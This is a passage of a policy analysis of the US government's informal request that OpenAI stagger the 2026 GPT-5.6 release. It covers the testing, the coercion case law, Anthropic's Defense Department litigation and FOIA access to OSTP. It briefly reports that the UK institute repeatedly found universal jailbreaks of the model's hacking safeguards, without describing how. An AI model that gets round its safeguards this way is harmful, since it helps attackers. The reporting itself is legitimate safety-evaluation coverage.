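OpenAI described the arrangement in three ways within two days. In the memo, Altman wrote that the government would be approving customers one by one. In the launch post, the company wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. At a launch-day briefing, executives said OpenAI sends the government a list and gets feedback on it, as WIRED reported in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. They said they could not share details of how the White House was approving the customers.

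Reporters mostly chose the strongest version, in which the government approves the customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers "must first be cleared by the U.S. government". An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), also describes the partners as approved by the administration, but the only words it quotes from OpenAI are "small group of trusted partners".

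The three descriptions can all be true. Suppose OpenAI sent officials 25 names, they objected to five, and OpenAI dropped those five. Legally, OpenAI would have chosen its own customers, and it could truthfully write that it had shared their names. Officials would still have had a veto, because OpenAI had decided to respect their objections.

The memo is probably the best guide to how OpenAI understood the arrangement, because Altman was explaining it to the people who had to carry it out, while the post was also for the White House to read. But he wrote the memo before the preview began, so it describes what he expected. The best test would be a case in which officials objected to a customer and OpenAI either served that customer anyway or turned it away, but no such case is public. OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 organisations when the Associated Press wrote about them, so outsiders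 could not ask them either.

A White House official later denied that the administration gives any such approval. A developer can avoid this kind of argument by agreeing at the start whether the arrangement is to "notify", "consult" or "approve", and it should use the same word with its staff, its customers and the public. It should also keep a dated log of the names it sent, the replies it got, and what it did about each one.

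### CAISI's testing and the end of the restriction

Testing continued during the preview. CAISI did the government's share of the testing, a source told Axios for *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed to answer questions. This was sensible because examiners who misread a result could get an explanation the same day, while a few slow email exchanges could use up much of a two-week timetable.

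Altman gave CNBC the only first-hand description of how the testing went. When the government's testers found something, OpenAI either agreed that it was a problem and proposed a fix, or replied that "this is actually, we think, a good behavior to have". He called the government's technical ability impressive. He had a reason to be polite, since he expected to bring the same officials another model soon, but his account of disagreeing with some of their findings is believable because it doesn't flatter either side.

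The system card's sections on safeguard testing describe the work of the UK institute and the private firms but do not mention CAISI. It is therefore unclear which tests CAISI ran, which versions of the model it had, or what result would have been good enough.

In every round of testing, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours, and these did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to fix each one reported, but at launch the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. If American officials knew this, they did not make resistance to universal jailbreaks a condition of the wide release. Yet in June, Commerce had imposed export controls on Anthropic after researchers found a much narrower jailbreak, so it is hard to infer a single technical standard from the two decisions.

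Politics may have helped to end the restriction. Commerce lifted its last controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, a week before OpenAI announced its launch date, and continuing to restrict GPT-5.6 after that would have been awkward to justify. Alternatively, the restriction may have ended only because CAISI had finished its work.

OpenAI announced the general release late on Tuesday, July 7. It added that it was "expanding preview access globally now", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leadership. A notice on the company's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, set the launch for 10 a.m. Pacific time on Thursday, July 9.

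### What OpenAI changed

Altman told CNBC that "we made many changes through the process", but did not describe any of them. The best public evidence of what changed comes from comparing the safety reports that OpenAI published at the start and end of the preview.

The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated June 26, lists five main points about the models' safety. The final card of July 9 adds a sixth, that OpenAI was taking "a more conservative approach" and that Sol's cyber safeguards "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. OpenAI admits that this will interfere with some harmless work, and it lets users retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

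This looks like a result of the preview, which would fit Altman's account, but some or all of the extra blocking may already have been in place on June 26. The comparison is with OpenAI's earlier models, not with Sol as it stood that day. Even if OpenAI tightened the safeguards in those 13 days, it could have been responding to the UK institute, the private testers or its own staff as easily as to CAISI.

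The timing of another improvement is even less clear. OpenAI's automated testing had found an attack that got past all the safeguards and succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After further fixes, the same attack never succeeded, but OpenAI does not say when it made those fixes. It had already reported the full 700,000 hours of computing time for this testing in the preview card, which means much of the work came before the preview.

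OpenAI's assessment of the danger did not change. In both cards, it rates all three models as High for cyber and for biological and chemical risk, and none as Critical.

In the introduction to the preview card, OpenAI repeats that it was limiting the release at the government's request. The company also dropped that passage from the introduction to the final card, where it describes the models as ready for wide release. Saving both versions would help anyone who studies the episode later.

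### What the delay cost and what it gained

The delay is hard to measure because OpenAI did not announce when it would have launched without the request. CNBC's interviewer put it at a couple of weeks, about the length of the preview.

OpenAI planned to use some of that time for testing anyway. Roytburg and Nolan reported that people would spend two more weeks attacking the model before the full launch, and the private firms' testing began on June 3 and lasted more than a month. A wide release on June 26 would have come before that testing ended. The company might have launched anyway and kept testing, but the preview let it fix, before the public release, every problem the private firms found.

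The clearest commercial harm to OpenAI was to its position against Anthropic. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on July 1, and for the next eight days Anthropic could offer its best public model to everyone while OpenAI could not do the same. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt the launch much. Early users quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* were enthusiastic, though some thought Fable was the stronger model.

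One of them, Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote about the time "when we lost access to 5.6". Another said he had been testing the model for months. Some outsiders had evidently used GPT-5.6 well before it was public. Browne did not explain why he lost access. If the government's request was the reason, it cut off people who already had the model as well as keeping it from others.

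Investors and executives complained more about the uncertainty than about the lost days. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky calling the situation "hugely bearish", because investors might value AI labs less if the government could delay their best products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". These are predictions from people with money at stake, and neither man estimated OpenAI's losses.

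David Sacks warned that limiting access to the best American models put the country's strategy at risk. Axios added that the use of Chinese open models had surged in recent weeks, but it linked the surge to customers' efforts to cut costs. The surge had also begun before the GPT-5.6 preview could have had much effect, and two weeks is very little time for customers to change suppliers.

OpenAI's gains are easier to identify, but it is harder to tell whether its own conduct produced them. It kept its models online, avoided any known legal order, and built working relationships with the officials who would review its next model. Altman predicted that the next round would be "much smoother", and the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September apparently was. By then, however, the White House had finished the August framework, which would probably have made a launch smoother for any developer.

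### The choices a developer has

OpenAI accepted the request, objected to it in public, and pressed for a quick end to the limit. That was a reasonable response for a company that had just watched a competitor lose two products. But OpenAI seems not to have tried some useful options, or at least it has not said that it did.

The first option is to narrow the request. OpenAI held back all three models, even though it said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on the market. It could have offered to limit only Sol and release the others, or at least Luna. Officials could have replied that OpenAI itself rated all three models High for cyber risk and reported that Terra, like Sol, could find pieces of attacks. Even so, the case for holding back Luna, the smallest model, was much weaker than the case for holding back Sol, the flagship.

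A developer can also limit abilities rather than customers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, it kept the most sensitive cyber and biological functions for vetted users, such as security researchers who had verified their identity. Everyone else got the same models with stricter blocking. A company could offer this on the first day, giving officials control over what worries them most without making ordinary users wait. This only works if the safeguards hold, and the UK institute's jailbreaks would have given officials a good reason to hesitate.

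An end date is probably the most valuable thing to ask for. "The coming weeks" was a hope, so officials could have let it slip without breaking a promise. A developer can agree to limit a release for, say, 14 days and then launch unless officials identify a specific unsolved problem. Officials then have to act to extend the limit, whereas under an open-ended request they can extend it by doing nothing. If officials won't commit to a date, the company can still announce its own. OpenAI did not do this until July 7, two days before the launch.

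Publishing the request protects both the company and the public. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing on the first day that the government had asked for the limit. But it did not publish the request's wording, its date or the names of the offices involved, and outsiders connected OSTP with the case only because of unnamed sources. A developer without a written request can summarize the conversation, ask the officials to correct the summary, and publish the parts that are not sensitive. Officials may dislike this, and a company that depends on their goodwill might prefer to wait until after the launch.

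OpenAI could also have refused, since no known law required it to agree. Refusing would have been risky 12 days after the Commerce directive, with Lutnick personally involved and a model that officials thought was as capable as Mythos. A refusal is easier to defend if the company has first offered a narrower limit and officials have rejected it without giving a reason.

Whichever course it takes, the developer should reply in writing within a day or so, even if the request came by phone. The reply should set out:

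- which offices made the request, and which official can confirm that the rest of the government agrees;
- which models and which functions the limit covers;
- whether officials will approve customers, comment on them or only be told who they are;
- which tests the government still wants to run, and what result or fix would end the limit;
- the date on which the limit ends unless officials explain in writing why it should continue.

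## How to judge whether a request can be refused

A developer can legally refuse any request to limit a release, but the White House and its critics disagree about whether it can do so safely. The White House says the choice belongs to the companies, while critics on the left and the right say the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that refusing the government can hurt a company much more than a few weeks' delay would.

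### The White House's position

The White House official who denied in July that GPT-5.6 had needed a "green light" also told Axios that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary. The official added that companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely.

The argument that a request can be refused is that neither a statute nor Executive Order 14409 requires a developer to get permission before launching a model. On this view, a developer that submits its model for testing and delays the launch has chosen to do so. This fits what is publicly known about GPT-5.6, since no account quotes an official threatening OpenAI.

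But the official was describing legal duties, while the critics are asking what happens to a company that refuses. The statement would also have been wrong about Anthropic a few weeks earlier, when the Commerce directive was in force.

### The argument that this is licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the fullest case for calling the system de facto licensing. He concedes that no single step created it, and his argument depends on how the steps fit together:

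1. On June 2, Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.
2. Ten days later, Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic's best models off the market, which showed every other developer what the government could do.
3. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6.
4. In July, the reported green light made government consent look like a normal stage of a launch.
5. In August, the White House completed a framework for reviewing models and kept it secret.

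Conner concludes that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the administration punishes companies that do not go along with its requests.

Conner's argument is weakest where it links the export controls to OpenAI's decision. Conner calls it "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. It surely did, but it also had other reasons for caution, because outside testers were still finding ways around the model's safeguards. Altman's public post on launch day is better evidence for Conner's argument. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said it had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". The request therefore changed OpenAI's plans, although Altman did not explain in the post why the company agreed.

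Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, reached the same conclusion from the other side of politics. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the preview opened, he argued that the June order had set up "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. According to a summary by SmarterX, he wants the government to regulate AI companies instead of individual models, with certified independent auditors checking each company against its own safety framework.

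The best answer to Ball is that Commerce acted against Anthropic under a 2018 export-control statute. It could have done so even if Trump had never signed the order, so repealing the order would not remove the threat. Ball's complaint about missing requirements still holds, but it also makes "licensing" a slightly odd word for the system. Someone who applies for a licence usually knows what to prove, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to bargain. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described the result as a series of company-specific interventions with few published standards.

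On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout welcomed its rejection of mandatory licensing in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). But he warned that the voluntary review could still become a "de facto gatekeeping regime" that favoured established companies. A client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how extensive a review process it created.

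The White House could reply that OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without breaking any known law. The government would then have had to find a legal power to stop the launch and defend using it. This is a good reply to the claim that licensing already exists for everyone, but it is unlikely to persuade a company that has just seen Commerce find such a power within days. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of late June 2026, when Commerce still controlled Fable 5 and OpenAI was sharing its customers' names with officials. How well it describes the months since depends largely on whether officials still choose who gets new models first.

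### CNBC's report that officials were choosing who gets access

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported on July 17, a week after GPT-5.6 reached the public, that the administration was deciding which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. It cited two people familiar with the matter. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice through their own programmes for cyber defenders, Project Glasswing and Daybreak.

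One source said Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would let the White House decide which companies got new models. CNBC also cited one person who said future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases and again called all such contact voluntary.

Under the executive order, developers and the government choose trusted partners together. If CNBC's sources were right, the actual practice went well beyond this. But CNBC's strongest claims each came from a single anonymous source and were partly predictions. CNBC also reported that the future of Glasswing and Daybreak was in doubt, yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra through Daybreak in September. That release weakens the report but doesn't refute it, because officials could have approved the list of Daybreak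 organisations beforehand.

### The security case for asking a company to wait

A request to delay a model can be reasonable even if the developer dislikes it. A model that finds and exploits software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. If defenders get it first, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers find them. A company can switch off a closed model after launch, but it cannot undo break-ins that have already happened. Officials may also have classified information about threats, while the developer is under pressure to launch before its rivals.

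Conner accepts much of this but objects to secret and unchecked control. He writes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate", and he thinks Congress may need to give the President a clear, temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review.

A delay helps only if defenders use the time and attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. CNBC noted in July that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. If officials had held GPT-5.6 back until autumn, attackers could have turned to a comparable Chinese model within weeks. The security case is therefore much stronger for a short delay with a stated purpose than for an open-ended one. Even a good security reason for requesting a delay does not give officials the legal authority to demand it.

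### The law on official pressure

The First Amendment lets officials criticise, persuade and ask, but it does not let them use threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban. The main guides to the difference are three Supreme Court cases, none of which involved AI.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not fine or prosecute anyone, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions to the attorney general. Police officers also visited to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that the distributor's compliance was not voluntary, because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.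 It rejected Rhode Island's argument that the commission had only given advice, which the distributor was free to ignore.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) involved an official with much more power. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she had told the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if it cut back its business with gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the suit to proceed. It asked whether someone could reasonably understand her conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the NRA's speech. To answer such questions, lower courts often look at four factors, which the Court discussed without treating them as a complete test:

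- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

Although the plaintiff won on this point, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is for anyone other than the company to sue. Two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before much of the government contact. The users therefore could not show that officials had caused their harm or would probably cause it again.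 The Court did not decide whether the pressure was unlawful.

A customer shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have better evidence of causation than the users in *Murthy*, because Altman publicly blamed the government's request. But the customer would still have to show that it would otherwise have had access and that losing access violated its own rights. By July 9 there was also no restriction left for a court to lift. OpenAI could have sued much more easily, but it chose to cooperate.

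### The four factors applied to GPT-5.6

The tone of the request was mild, as far as outsiders know. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have been blunter when he reportedly called to warn Altman. "Warn" might mean he threatened OpenAI, or only told Altman that some agencies were not ready. His exact words would matter a great deal in court.

OSTP and ONCD have no regulatory authority over AI releases, but Lutnick has export-control powers and had used them against Anthropic 12 days before he spoke to Altman. The Court noted in *Vullo* that people are less likely to feel free to ignore an official who has greater and more direct authority over them.

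The evidence on whether OpenAI felt threatened is mixed. Altman reportedly told employees that a limited preview was the fastest way to a wide release, which suggests he thought OpenAI needed the government's goodwill. But OpenAI publicly criticised the arrangement on the first day, and companies that feel threatened tend to avoid public criticism. Altman later praised the officials involved. OpenAI has not publicly said that anyone threatened it.

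The last factor is the weakest for OpenAI, because no public account describes an official mentioning consequences. The company could argue that nobody needed to mention them so soon after the Commerce directive. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar point about export controls when he wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, that the government should not hang "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". But this argument must have some limit, because if a recent show of power were enough by itself, Commerce could hardly ask any AI company for anything without coercing it.

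On the public evidence, a coercion claim against OSTP or ONCD alone would probably fail. A claim against Commerce would have a better chance, but it would depend on the June 24 call. A developer that gets such a call should have a second person listen and should write down the official's words the same day.

### How much OSTP's lack of power matters

OSTP's lack of regulatory power helps the government on one factor, but *Bantam Books* shows that this factor is not decisive. The Rhode Island commission in that case also had no power to punish, but its notices worked because they referred to a prosecutor who had that power.

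What exactly OSTP says therefore matters. If one of its officials tells a developer, "We'd like two more weeks of testing," that is a request from an adviser. If the official adds that Commerce is considering another export directive, the request begins to look like the notices in *Bantam Books*. No published account says that OSTP mentioned Commerce's powers to OpenAI.

A threat from OSTP is also only as credible as its support elsewhere in government. Kratsios cannot order Lutnick to restrict a model, though he can try to persuade Lutnick or the President. If Commerce has shown no interest in a model, a developer can treat an OSTP request much like advice. In the GPT-5.6 case, Lutnick's call left the developer little reason to do so, whether or not he and OSTP had coordinated.

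It would also be hard to hold a White House adviser responsible for another agency's actions. When Anthropic sued over its treatment by the Defense Department, it named the Executive Office of the President, which includes OSTP, as a defendant. Anthropic later conceded it had no evidence that the Executive Office helped carry out the measures, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the office on every claim. If OSTP urged another agency to punish a developer, the developer might never find out, and would probably have to sue the agency that acted.

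### Whether releasing a model is speech

The coercion cases protect speech, and it is not settled whether releasing an AI model is speech. If a release is not speech, a developer cannot use these cases to challenge a request to delay a launch, however threatening the request was.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. In their view, the amendment probably also protects text that people produce with a model, as it protects what they write with any other tool, but it gives the model itself no speech rights. Mark and Scher favour requiring government approval for dangerous models, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the protection.

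The nearest precedent is a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program, Snuffle. He argued that the program communicated ideas to other researchers, and a federal district court agreed that the licence rule restricted speech. But as Mark and Scher note, the case is not binding precedent, and later courts have looked at how far software is functional rather than expressive. That makes Bernstein's argument harder to make for GPT-5.6, because officials were worried about what the model could do to other people's computers.

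The limit on GPT-5.6 also kept customers from using a service, and OpenAI had no plan to publish the model's weights. OpenAI's best argument would therefore be that officials had restricted what its customers could write and learn with the model. The government would answer that it was limiting access to a hacking tool and had no interest in anyone's opinions. In *Vullo*, by contrast, the alleged purpose was to punish a group for its views on guns.

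The answer would change if officials objected to the content of a model's output. Conner worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to that content as a condition of release. A request to make the output less critical of the President would fit the coercion cases much better than a request for more tests of the model's hacking ability, even if the same officials made both requests in the same tone.

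If courts did treat a release as speech, informal requests could be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a formal licensing law, because a phone call from the White House comes with no deadline, written reasons or appeal. Mark and Scher think an approval system could survive such a challenge because it would have procedural safeguards, although Congress would first have to create it by statute.

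A developer's public criticism of a request is much more clearly protected, because criticizing the government is speech under any interpretation. In 2026, two courts disagreed about how far that protection helps a company that has also refused to do what the government wanted.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The dispute was over a contract, not a model release. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department (the Department of War in court papers) told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not safe or reliable enough for those uses and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

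On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

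Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and the ban on contractors in a post. This was coercive under all four factors, because Hegseth had power over military contracts, set a deadline and named the penalties, and Anthropic went to court over those penalties.

Hegseth relied on two supply chain laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She noted that the department had accepted the same two restrictions for years, and that nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. In its own memorandum, the department complained about the company's "increasingly hostile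 manner through the press". Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, reported that she entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the supply chain risk designation.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the court noted Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding and still won a share in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. The department acted only when negotiations failed, so the majority concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal.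 Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, and she did not address the speech question.

The wording of the two statutes may explain part of the difference. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the law in the D.C. case covers "any person". But the judges also interpreted much the same events differently. Lin's account better explains why Hegseth and Trump publicly attacked the company's attitude and banned business unrelated to the military, while the D.C. majority's better explains why the government had put up with years of criticism before that week.

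The government's supporters say that Lin gave too little weight to the military's problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a much weaker reason to bar a company that makes army boots, for example, from using Claude in its accounts department.

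On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won its California challenge to the wider ban but remains excluded from the Defense Department's supply chain under the D.C. ruling.

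CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk. But the decision is a poor fit for a company that only refuses to delay a public launch. The D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, so the department could not be sure it would work when needed. Launching a model two weeks early does not make the government's own software less reliable. The court's reasoning about speech could still apply, though, because officials could say they were punishing the refusal and not the company's opinions.

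### What a refusal could cost

Administration officials said that Anthropic also refused a request, and that they turned to export controls only after it would not pause Fable 5. The model was then unavailable for nearly three weeks, while OpenAI, which agreed to the request it received, had a 13-day limited preview. The two cases are not fully comparable, because Fable 5 was already on sale and researchers had found a specific weakness in it.

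| Possible cost | Who could impose it | What happened to Anthropic | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce | Both models went offline for all customers | Argue that remote use is not an export, though court review is very limited |
| Lost contracts | Each agency | The Defense Department cancelled its contracts | Weak, unless the agency was punishing speech |
| Supply chain exclusion | The Defense Department and, under one of the laws, other agencies | One court struck it down and another upheld it | Argue that the statute does not cover the conduct |
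| Compulsory supply | The President, under the Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened it | Challenge the use of the Act in court |

OSTP cannot impose any of these consequences by itself. Lost contracts are probably the easiest to justify, since even Judge Lin wrote that the Defense Department could choose whatever AI supplier it liked. If an agency let a contract lapse, without angry posts or a formal label, the company would have little to challenge.

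Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures are Anthropic's own, but the government produced no evidence to rebut them. It pointed instead to Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring, when an injunction was already blocking the measures.

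Courts can reduce such losses but may act too slowly to save a launch. Anthropic sued on March 9 and won its first injunction on March 26. That was fast for a federal court, but those 17 days were still longer than the whole GPT-5.6 preview. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case.

Anthropic also had an unusual advantage, because the government still wanted its technology. The day after the formal designation, a senior Defense Department official wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and the NSA was reportedly using the model. A smaller developer with an ordinary model could not count on officials returning to negotiate.

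Refusing is therefore safest for a company that does little federal business, has a product that does not depend on foreign users or staff, and receives the request from OSTP alone. It is most dangerous when Commerce is involved and the model has a known weakness that officials could cite. Most frontier developers employ foreign nationals and sell abroad, which makes refusing riskier for them. A short delay with a fixed end date will often harm them less than refusing, even if they would eventually win in court.

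Before deciding, a developer should ask the official in writing how the government will respond to a refusal. If the answer is "nothing", the developer has a document that would embarrass anyone who later tried to punish it. An answer that lists consequences would be evidence of a threat. Officials may well not reply, in which case the developer should assume they want to keep their options open. A developer that refuses should give specific reasons, so that nobody can easily claim later that it ignored the danger.

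## How to check the process from outside

The White House does not plan to publish the August framework, and companies that it did not invite to the briefings "remain in the dark", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The benchmark and its threshold are classified, but Executive Order 14409 does not classify the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes.

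The government's testers have also become harder to follow. The AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote that the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, days after Trump signed the order. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had recently received a request to report informally to an office of the White House. (The report calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, evidently CAISI's new name.)

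Anyone who wants to know whether OSTP asked a developer for something, and why, has to file a records request, go through Congress or, in a few situations, sue.

### The arguments over secrecy

The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said that the document is still changing. Some secrecy is easy to justify. A developer that knew the exact threshold could present a model so that it scored just below it, and attackers could use a public list of trusted partners to find out which organisations hold an unreleased hacking tool.

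These reasons apply much more to the benchmark and the partner lists than to the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent, where for decades the government has published technical thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how officials tested a product. The fact that the framework is still changing is a weak reason for secrecy, because agencies routinely publish and revise guidance.

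Twenty-eight organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to release the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, and they sent a copy to Kratsios. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details published.

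They also argued that secrecy favours the largest AI companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Ashley Gold, Semafor, 2026) reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. A company that knows the rules can plan its launch date and prepare a secure place for the examiners to work, while a newcomer must first find out whom to contact.

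The advantage may be larger for customers who get early access. A security firm with an unreleased model can find flaws that its competitors cannot, and De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access without any published criteria for choosing them. CISA had a similar problem with its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, an industry partnership it set up in 2021. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), CISA never published clear membership criteria and drew the first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies. CISA's advisory committee later told it to clarify how organisations could join.

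Still, nobody has publicly documented a small developer that lost a customer or delayed a launch because it had not seen the framework. The burden of review also falls mainly on the largest companies for now. The argument that the process favors incumbents is strongest for a firm excluded from early access and for a smaller developer about to reach the frontier.

### Whether records law reaches OSTP

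Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond and may withhold only what fits one of nine exemptions. The Act does not cover the President's closest advisers, so whether it applies to OSTP depends on whether the office counts as an agency or as part of that group.

In *Soucie v. David* (1971), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that OSTP's predecessor, the Office of Science and Technology, was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Two citizens wanted an expert report on the supersonic airliner that the government was then funding. The government argued that the office was part of the President's staff. The court disagreed because the office also had the job of evaluating federal research programmes, which gave it a function beyond advising the President. The 1976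 statute gives OSTP's director a similar duty to evaluate federal work, and OSTP accepts that FOIA applies to it. OSTP has its own FOIA regulations and received 239 requests in fiscal 2025, according to its *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (2026).

The science adviser's papers may fall outside FOIA. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), journalists wanted notes of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls, including some from his years as national security adviser. The Supreme Court held that FOIA does not cover the President's immediate personal staff, or units of the Executive Office whose only function is to advise and assist the President. Kissinger's notes from his years as national security adviser did not become State Department records merely because he took them to his office there when he became secretary of state.

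Kissinger held both posts for about two years, but the Court never had to decide how to divide the papers of someone holding two jobs at once. Kratsios's records raise that question. Executive Order 14409 names him as science adviser, so the government could argue that anything he wrote under the order belongs to the White House and not to OSTP. OSTP reminds requesters in the FOIA section of its *Science* web page that the White House Office is separate.

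The table gives the likely position for the records that matter most.

| Record | Probable status | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An OSTP employee's email asking a developer to limit a release | OSTP record, open to a request | Any confidential business information in it |
| The same email from Kratsios | Disputed | He may have written it as science adviser |
| Kratsios's advice to the President about a model | Presidential record | No public access before 2034 |
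| His comments to the NSA on whether a model is covered | NSA record, if the agency kept them | Classification and the protection for internal advice |
| A phone call to a developer | No record, unless someone took notes | An agency need not create a record to answer a request |

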